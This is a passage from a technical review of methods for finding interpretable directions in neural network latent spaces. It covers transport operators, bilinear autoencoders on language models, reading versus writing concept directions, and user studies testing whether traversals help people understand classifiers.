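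Their local version follows the same plan to find directions v with J(x)v = 0 at each point x. It estimates the slopes in J(x) by fitting simple curves to nearby data, and a network learns only how to weight each data point. In a test with six inputs and four observed quantities, which leaves two free directions at every point, learned weights did better than fixed ones at all sample sizes. A network that predicted the directions directly did much worse. A theorem of Frobenius guarantees that such directions fit together into surfaces on which all the quantities stay constant, as long as the number of free directions is the same everywhere.

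This approach doesn't require pairs, but it does require observed values of f, which are a kind of label. For faces, f could be the output of a classifier. The equation would then find moves that leave this output unchanged, but those moves could produce unrealistic faces. Transport operators instead learn changes that occur between real examples, but they need a separate stage to identify which changes preserve the class.

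Some methods look for symmetries of the data. As Karjol and colleagues describe it, LieGAN trains generators against an adversary so that transformed samples keep the same distribution as the originals. Rotation meets this condition when the data are points spread evenly around a ring. Natural variation need not meet it. For example, adding a smile to every portrait makes smiles more common than in the original data. An operator learned from pairs does not have to preserve the distribution.

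### Curved structure in language models

The methods so far move points along paths. Bilinear autoencoders describe the surfaces on which points lie, and researchers have applied them to language models, whose internal activations are vectors with no picture to decode. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, compute each latent number as a product of two ordinary linear features of the activation x:

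zⱼ = (lⱼᵀx)(rⱼᵀx)

Sums of such products can represent any quadratic function xᵀWx with a symmetric matrix W. If W is the identity, the function is the squared distance from the origin, which is 1 on the inner of the two concentric rings and 4 on the outer one, so it separates the rings, which no single linear feature can do. The decoder uses the encoder's weights in reverse to reconstruct the table of products of all pairs of entries of x, rather than x itself. Since x and −x have the same products, the autoencoder cannot distinguish them.

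The main attraction is that one can find the few dimensions that matter for a latent from the weights, without running any text through the model. The eigenvectors of W with the largest absolute eigenvalues span these dimensions. Dooms and Gauderis computed them for a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and then projected activations into the resulting three-dimensional spaces to see their shape. The first digits of years formed a circle, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle. The researchers inspected about 50 candidates. Most concepts lay mainly along straight lines, but roughly half of the candidates also showed some curved structure.

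The May 2026 follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compares three versions on Qwen 3.5, in which each latent can use one squared feature, a sparse combination of several, or any combination. Reconstruction error fell in that order at every layer tested, which indicates that one-dimensional features miss real structure. Five dimensions captured most of the sparse combinations well. But latents in the unrestricted version spread over many more dimensions, so the low-dimensional shapes come partly from the sparsity constraint.

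The paper also compared training runs that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, but the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The airfoil autoencoders similarly learned the same arrangement each time, with different axes.

A surface does not specify how to move along it, so it is not yet a direction of variation. In principle, one could derive the movement from W. The value xᵀWx stays constant along expm(cA)x whenever AᵀW + WA = 0, so a quadratic latent comes with a family of operators that move points along its surface. If W is the identity, the matrices A that satisfy this condition are exactly the generators of rotations. Neither paper derives these operators. The follow-up names causal tests as the most fruitful next task and suggests that the learned geometry could keep edits to a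 model's activations on the manifold. The circle of years describes how the activations are arranged, but without such tests it is unknown whether moving around the circle would change the year that the model writes.

### Paths, pairs and supervision

The last column of the table concerns what happens when one continues a path beyond the examples that defined it.

| Method | Path | Pairs needed for training | Supervision | Extending a path |
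|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport operators | Curved, from one matrix for the whole space | Yes, similar examples | ImageNet classifier to choose pairs; class labels to set ranges | Yes, with a larger coefficient; best in the 2021 test |
| β-VAE | Straight, along one axis | No | None | Possible, but the line soon leaves the data |
| Contractive autoencoder | Straight, in a plane that differs at each point | No | None | Short distances only |
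| Decoder geodesics | Curved, shortest between two points | No, but each path needs two end points or a starting velocity | None with pixel distance; a classifier with perceptual distance | Yes, but errors grow quickly |
| Recognition-trained, straight | Straight, the same everywhere | No, the generator makes them | None | Until the image degrades |
| Recognition-trained, curved | Curved, but never closed | No, the generator makes them | None | Larger head turns than straight paths of equal length |
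| Symmetry discovery, global | Curved, from one matrix | No | Observed values of a function | Yes, wherever the symmetry holds |
| Symmetry discovery, local | Curved, built from directions at each point | No | Observed values of several functions | Step by step, while the number of free directions stays the same |
| Bilinear autoencoders | A quadratic surface, with no path along it | No | None | Not defined |

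## Whether the directions make a representation easier to understand

Connor and colleagues present their operators as semantically meaningful changes that can also show what a classifier ignores. For such directions to help anyone understand a representation, four things have to be true:

1. A direction has much the same effect on different inputs.
2. People can name that effect and agree on the name.
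3. The effect comes from the representation, and not from the decoder, the rule for choosing pairs or the fine-tuning.
4. Somebody who knows the direction can predict what a network will do, or find a fault in it.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. For example, an operator might add a smile to every face but still inaccurately describe the autoencoder before fine-tuning.

### The measurement on faces

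Connor and colleagues checked their face operators with a 16-output classifier for attributes such as smiling, beards, hair colour and pale skin. They moved a latent vector along one operator, decoded it at each step, and plotted the classifier's probabilities. Their examples show changes in hair colour, pale skin and smiling, and one in which sunglasses and a beard change together.

Moving the vector and looking at the output gives better evidence than a correlation between a latent number and an attribute. But the plots cover only a few selected operators of the 40. If one in a hundred of the 640 operator-attribute pairs matched well by accident, about six would look convincing. The paper gives no score over all the operators, so we don't know how many of them change one attribute, several or none. It also reports no test in which people other than the researchers named the changes.

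The evidence that the operators have consistent effects is also limited. The researchers observe that an operator makes a similar change to several inputs, but they show this for only a handful of operators. Their display of all 40 applies every operator to the same face, so it cannot show whether any of them would change another face in the same way.

The existing classifier could settle much of this. For each operator, attribute and face, one would compute the change in the classifier's log-odds:

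Δ = a(g(expm(cΨ)z)) − a(g(z))

Here a is the log-odds of the attribute, g is the decoder and c is one fixed coefficient. The average of Δ over many faces is not enough to justify calling an operator "smile". An operator that raises the log-odds of smiling by 2 on every face has the same average as one that raises them by 6 on half the faces and lowers them by 2 on the rest, but only the first should be called "smile". The spread of Δ would distinguish the two.

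Another problem is that the operator for sunglasses and beards could be called "sunglasses", "beard" or "masculine", since both features are presumably more common on men in celebrity photographs. Each name leads to a different prediction about how the operator would change a woman's face.

Requiring each direction to work across the whole latent space may also make reconstruction less accurate. *LatentGandr* (2026) divides the latent space of an image generator into overlapping neighbourhoods and runs principal component analysis separately in each. On pictures of wild animals, six local directions reconstructed the latent vectors better than eight global ones. However, a name learned for a direction in one neighbourhood may not apply in the next. Operators are a compromise, since the same matrix is used everywhere but produces a different velocity at each point. Nobody has measured whether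 the resulting change keeps the same meaning from point to point.

### What people can name

The most direct human test of latent directions is interactive reconstruction. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed people two decoded images and asked them to make the first match the second by moving sliders, one for each latent coordinate. Someone who knows what each slider does can pick the right one and move it the right way without experimenting.

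The experiment used two artificial datasets with known factors. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in kind, size, rotation and position, and Sinelines contains curves made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. For these datasets, the comparison included a "true" model whose sliders control exactly the known factors. The experiment also used handwritten digits, for which no true model exists. Fifteen online workers did the task for each artificial dataset, using all three models, while each digit model had a separate group of fifteen. All the models in the table have five latent coordinates.

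| Data | Model | Images matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
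| Digits | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network trained to have informative latent coordinates, and a β-TCVAE is a VAE trained to make its coordinates statistically independent. The methods designed for disentanglement helped, but the digit model trained with class labels was the easiest to use.

The gap is probably larger than the table shows. For the digits, Ross and colleagues kept only participants who matched at least one of seven images. With ten latent coordinates instead of five, 88% of participants passed this filter for the model with digit labels, but only 42% did for the plain autoencoder. The plain autoencoder's average therefore excludes the 58% of participants who matched none of the images.

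In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud while they worked and had the option of writing a name beside each slider. On average, only a fifth of them were able to name a given coordinate of the plain autoencoder, which had five. For one slider of the model with digit labels, students independently wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate", which nearly agree. For one slider of the β-TCVAE, which was trained without labels, they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". One student felt they understood what certain sliders did but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

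These results concern the coordinates of a latent space, and operators might well be easier to name than the coordinates of the autoencoder they start from. A simple test would be to let each slider control one operator's coefficient. But forty sliders may be too many. Ross and colleagues warn that many tens of dimensions could overwhelm people, and suggest grouping the dimensions or testing subsets.

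*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) offers a more recent check, using language models. It finds axes of writing style without supervision, keeps the two most prominent for each prompt, and labels them automatically. For the best model, Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes had a label that matched a trait people had asked for, compared with 35.3% for DeepSeek-7B. Agreement between the human annotators was only 47.2%, so requiring a name that people agree on is a demanding standard. Matching labels is also weaker than the slider test, because it doesn't require anyone to use the axis.

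### What belongs to the representation

Fine-tuning is the clearest reason not to treat the operators as facts about an autoencoder, because it changes the latent space to fit them, and the final operators describe that changed space. Connor and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data in their work on faces.

Fine-tuning reshapes the latent space, which helps with generating images but is a drawback for inspecting an existing network, because it changes the representation being inspected. Someone who wants to study the original representation can stop before fine-tuning. This was enough for the walking data but not for the rotated digits, where the full turn appeared only after fine-tuning. For faces, one could apply each operator before and after fine-tuning and compare which attributes change, but the researchers report no such comparison. The classifier that selects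 the pairs is another outside influence on the learned directions.

The decoder can also introduce changes of its own. If the training images show beards only on men, it may produce a man's face when a latent vector moves towards a beard, and a viewer would attribute the whole change to the direction. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) propose a check that needs no labels. They decode the moved vector, encode the output, and examine where the new vector lies in the latent space. They call this the latent response, h(z) = f(g(z)), where g is the decoder and f is the encoder.

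In the concentric rings example, adding 1 to the second coordinate of (1, 0), a point on the inner ring, gives (1, 1), which is in the gap between the rings. If the round trip returns this point to the nearest point on a ring, it lands at about (0.71, 0.71), so an attempt to change only the second coordinate has changed both. Rotating a point along the ring keeps it on the ring, so the round trip would leave it unaltered.

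Leeb and colleagues turn this into a table for VAEs. They replace coordinate j with a random value and measure how much coordinate k of the response changes:

Mⱼₖ² = ½ E |hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z)|²

If Mⱼⱼ is near 0, changing coordinate j has no effect that the encoder can detect. If it is near 1, the encoder recovers the change almost completely. Two coordinates that strongly affect each other may jointly represent one periodic variable, as on the rings, and should then be treated together. The researchers also warn that a coordinate can correlate with a property of the data even if changing the coordinate and decoding the result leaves that property unchanged.

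The same round-trip test would work for operators. If f(g(z(c))) stays close to z(c) along the whole path, the encoder and decoder are at least consistent with each other there. But because they were trained together, they could have the same error, so consistency would not rule out the case of the bearded man.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Even in a fixed network, "the direction for smiling" can refer to two different things. One direction serves to read how much smile a vector contains. Another serves to write more smile into it. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, start from a simple model of the vectors inside a vision network:

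x = αs + βd

Here α is the amount of the concept and s is its writing direction. The other term is a distractor, an unrelated signal with amount β and direction d. Reading α requires a vector w with w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so that the distractor cancels.

Let s = (1, 0) be the direction for smiling and d = (1, 1) the direction for the brightness of the picture, so that x = αs + βd has smile α and brightness β. Then w = (1, −1) measures smiling exactly, because w·x = (α + β) − β = α. Adding s to a vector raises the smile by 1 and leaves the brightness unchanged, but adding w raises the smile by 2 and lowers the brightness by 1. So w is the wrong direction to move along, because the traversal would suggest that the network entangles smiles with darkness.

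This happens in practice because people often find concept directions by training a linear classifier to separate examples with and without the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that such a classifier picks up distractors in order to separate the examples better, which can turn its weights away from the true direction of the concept. With the reading values z = w·x in hand, one can instead estimate the writing direction as

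ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

This is reliable only if the concept varies independently of everything else. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that concepts such as "car" and "tree" exclude each other, and they reduce the resulting bias by using only examples that contain the concept. On artificial data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, their unsupervised method recovered all three pairs of directions. The test was favourable because the data followed the model above.

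An operator moves a latent vector, and the decoder turns the movement into a visible change, such as a smile. This does not show that another network using the same latent vectors would detect smiling along the operator's path.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both roles for sparse autoencoder features in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. It gave each feature an input score, for how well the feature matches the words that activate it, and an output score, for how much amplifying the feature promotes its associated words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it a little did nothing and amplifying it a lot produced the word "school" over and over.

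Choosing features by their effect on the output greatly improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average number of concept-related words in a short generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, the filter raised the score at one layer from 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 1.08 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

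Later work supports this. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) finds almost no overlap between the coordinates that indicate a concept inside a transformer and those that cause the model to express it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to control it.

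### Tests with known answers

Some researchers have built data with known underlying concepts to check whether a method isolates those concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated more than 380,000 sentences from a grammar that fixed each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two language models' activations for these sentences.

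By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated. Most were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers then amplified the best-correlated feature for each concept and measured the change in the log-odds of every concept at the model's last layer. They define the selectivity of a feature as

|Δ for the intended concept| / Σ |Δ for each value of the other concepts|

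Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and the correlations in the training data. With about eight unrelated values in the sum, a selectivity of 0.3 means each moved about 40% as much as the intended one. A feature for positive sentiment could also affect tense and subject area. At least one feature in each setting did considerably better than the average, so a paper that showed only its best examples would be misleading.

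When Mueller and colleagues amplified two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects did not come from features interfering with one another. Two directions can therefore be independent, in that their effects add, while each changes several concepts. The test used simple sentences and only four concepts, which should have made separation easier. The same selectivity score, computed over all 16 attributes for the face operators, would expose the pairing of sunglasses and beards.

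Mathematics also provides known answers, because its concepts have exact definitions. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed a reading vector for each of 201 mathematical concepts by averaging a language model's activations on texts about the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. He also computed a writing vector for each concept's name, which is the direction that most strongly makes the model produce that name. The median cosine between the reading and writing vectors was 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in the other, about what unrelated directions give. For emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09, still small.

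Adding the reading vectors to the models' activations changed the text very little. Inserting one sentence about a concept into a text raised the reading on that concept's vector by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model, acting as judge, detected the difference. Steering with the vectors raised the reading more, by 0.21, but the judge detected almost nothing. A concept's measured score can therefore rise without the concept appearing in the output. The attribute classifier for faces might have the same weakness, and a few human ratings of the decoded pictures would show whether a higher smile score goes with a visible smile.

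Gangloff also compared the vectors with a graph of which mathematical structures include which others. The vectors reflected how close two structures are in the graph, but not which one includes the other. Simple word statistics from the texts captured this closeness at least as well. But a probe on the model's activations could detect whether an object is an instance of a structure, so the model had one-way information that the vectors did not reflect. A set of directions can therefore give some idea of what a representation contains, but information missing from the directions may still be in the representation.

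### A map of what a classifier ignores

The most practical use Connor and colleagues propose for their operators relies on the coefficient encoder, which learns how far each operator can move an example before a classifier's answer changes. They average the predicted scales over all examples of a class to produce a table with a row for each class and a column for each operator. A large entry means that the classifier usually keeps its answer when that operator changes members of that class, while a small entry means that even a slight change may alter the answer.

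On Fashion-MNIST, most operators leave the classifier's answer unchanged for trousers and sandals, but few do for coats and shirts. A reader could predict from this that altering a picture of a coat is more likely to change the answer than altering a picture of trousers, though that is unsurprising. The individual entries are more interesting. If an operator preserves the answer for coats but changes it for shirts, its traversal may show what the classifier uses to tell the two apart.

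The clothing classifier is a small network with one hidden layer that works on latent vectors, so the table may not apply to a classifier that works on photographs.

A large entry in the table also has two possible explanations. Suppose one operator makes trousers slightly wider, and another fuses the legs until a person would see a dress. If the classifier labels all the images "trousers", both operators get large entries, but only the second reveals a fault in the classifier. The table helps identify which operators to check, but a person has to inspect the traversal to tell the two cases apart. Connor and colleagues do not report finding a fault this way, or testing whether the table predicts the classifier's mistakes on new images.

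### Whether people find the fault

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether images that change gradually help people find out what a classifier relies on. They generated images of two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and left background and posture unrelated to it. After training a classifier on these images, they could measure how much each attribute influenced it.

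They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 people online, of whom 192 gave usable answers. Each person watched tutorial videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, using one of three aids:

- a plain grid of images sorted by the classifier's score;
- interpolations, in which each row shows one animal changing as its score rises;
- automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images.

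The interpolations follow a straight line. The classifier was an invertible network that turned each image into a vector z and computed the image's score as w·z plus a constant. The researchers added multiples of w to z and inverted the network to get the new images. Exact inversion avoids the blur and reconstruction errors of an autoencoder.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

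| Attribute | Sorted grid | Interpolations | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the interpolations and the plain grid did not differ significantly in the statistical tests. Interpolations helped people notice the colour bias, which was the hard one to find, but they also led some people to think the background mattered. The researchers measured a background change of 0.045 along the interpolations, compared with 0.662 for leg position on the same scale. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it mattered.

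This kind of side effect is expected given the distinction between reading and writing. The vector w is the direction the classifier reads, so moving along it can also change distractors. This explanation is tentative, because Sixt and colleagues do not analyse the side effect in these terms and the comparisons for single attributes were not among the registered hypotheses.

Unlike operators, the interpolations also followed the classifier's own weights, so every row related to its decision. A person with 40 operators would first have to work out which ones matter to the classifier, perhaps from the table of scales. Finding a bias may not be enough, because participants in pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

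### How far to trust a traversal

Traversals are useful because they let people see effects they had not thought to look for, such as the colour bias or the removal of the background from a generated photograph. A traversal also holds the starting example fixed, so viewers don't have to compare pictures that differ in many ways at once. And because it changes the latent vector itself, it avoids the problem of features that correlate with a concept but don't affect the output.

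The case against traversals is partly about side effects, like the shifting background, and partly about the format. Ross and colleagues also tested people with printed rows of images, the form in which most papers show traversals. Participants saw an image and said whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using either traversals or grouped examples. Neither version reliably separated the true models from the plain autoencoders. On Sinelines, people with grouped examples did better on the autoencoder (81% correct) than on the true factors (65%). In think-aloud sessions, participants matched pictures by eye and didn't try to work out what the coordinate meant, which may explain the results.

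Some failures came from the layout. People struggled with traversals that moved a shape horizontally, along the row of pictures, but answered questions about its vertical position almost perfectly. They also had trouble with rotation, because the lowest and highest values look nearly the same. Operators with nearly closed paths would regularly cause the same problem. A slider avoids much of it, since the viewer sees the change happen over time and can stop anywhere.

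A traversal therefore seems most useful as a source of hypotheses. Someone who suspects from a traversal that a classifier relies on hair colour can sort real photographs into a grid by the classifier's score and see whether hair colour changes with it. The sorted grid is also the natural standard for judging operators. A study could test whether people who have both the grid and the operators find more faults, or fewer false ones, than people who have only the grid. Sixt and colleagues estimate that a study comparing one method with their grid would cost about £1,400.
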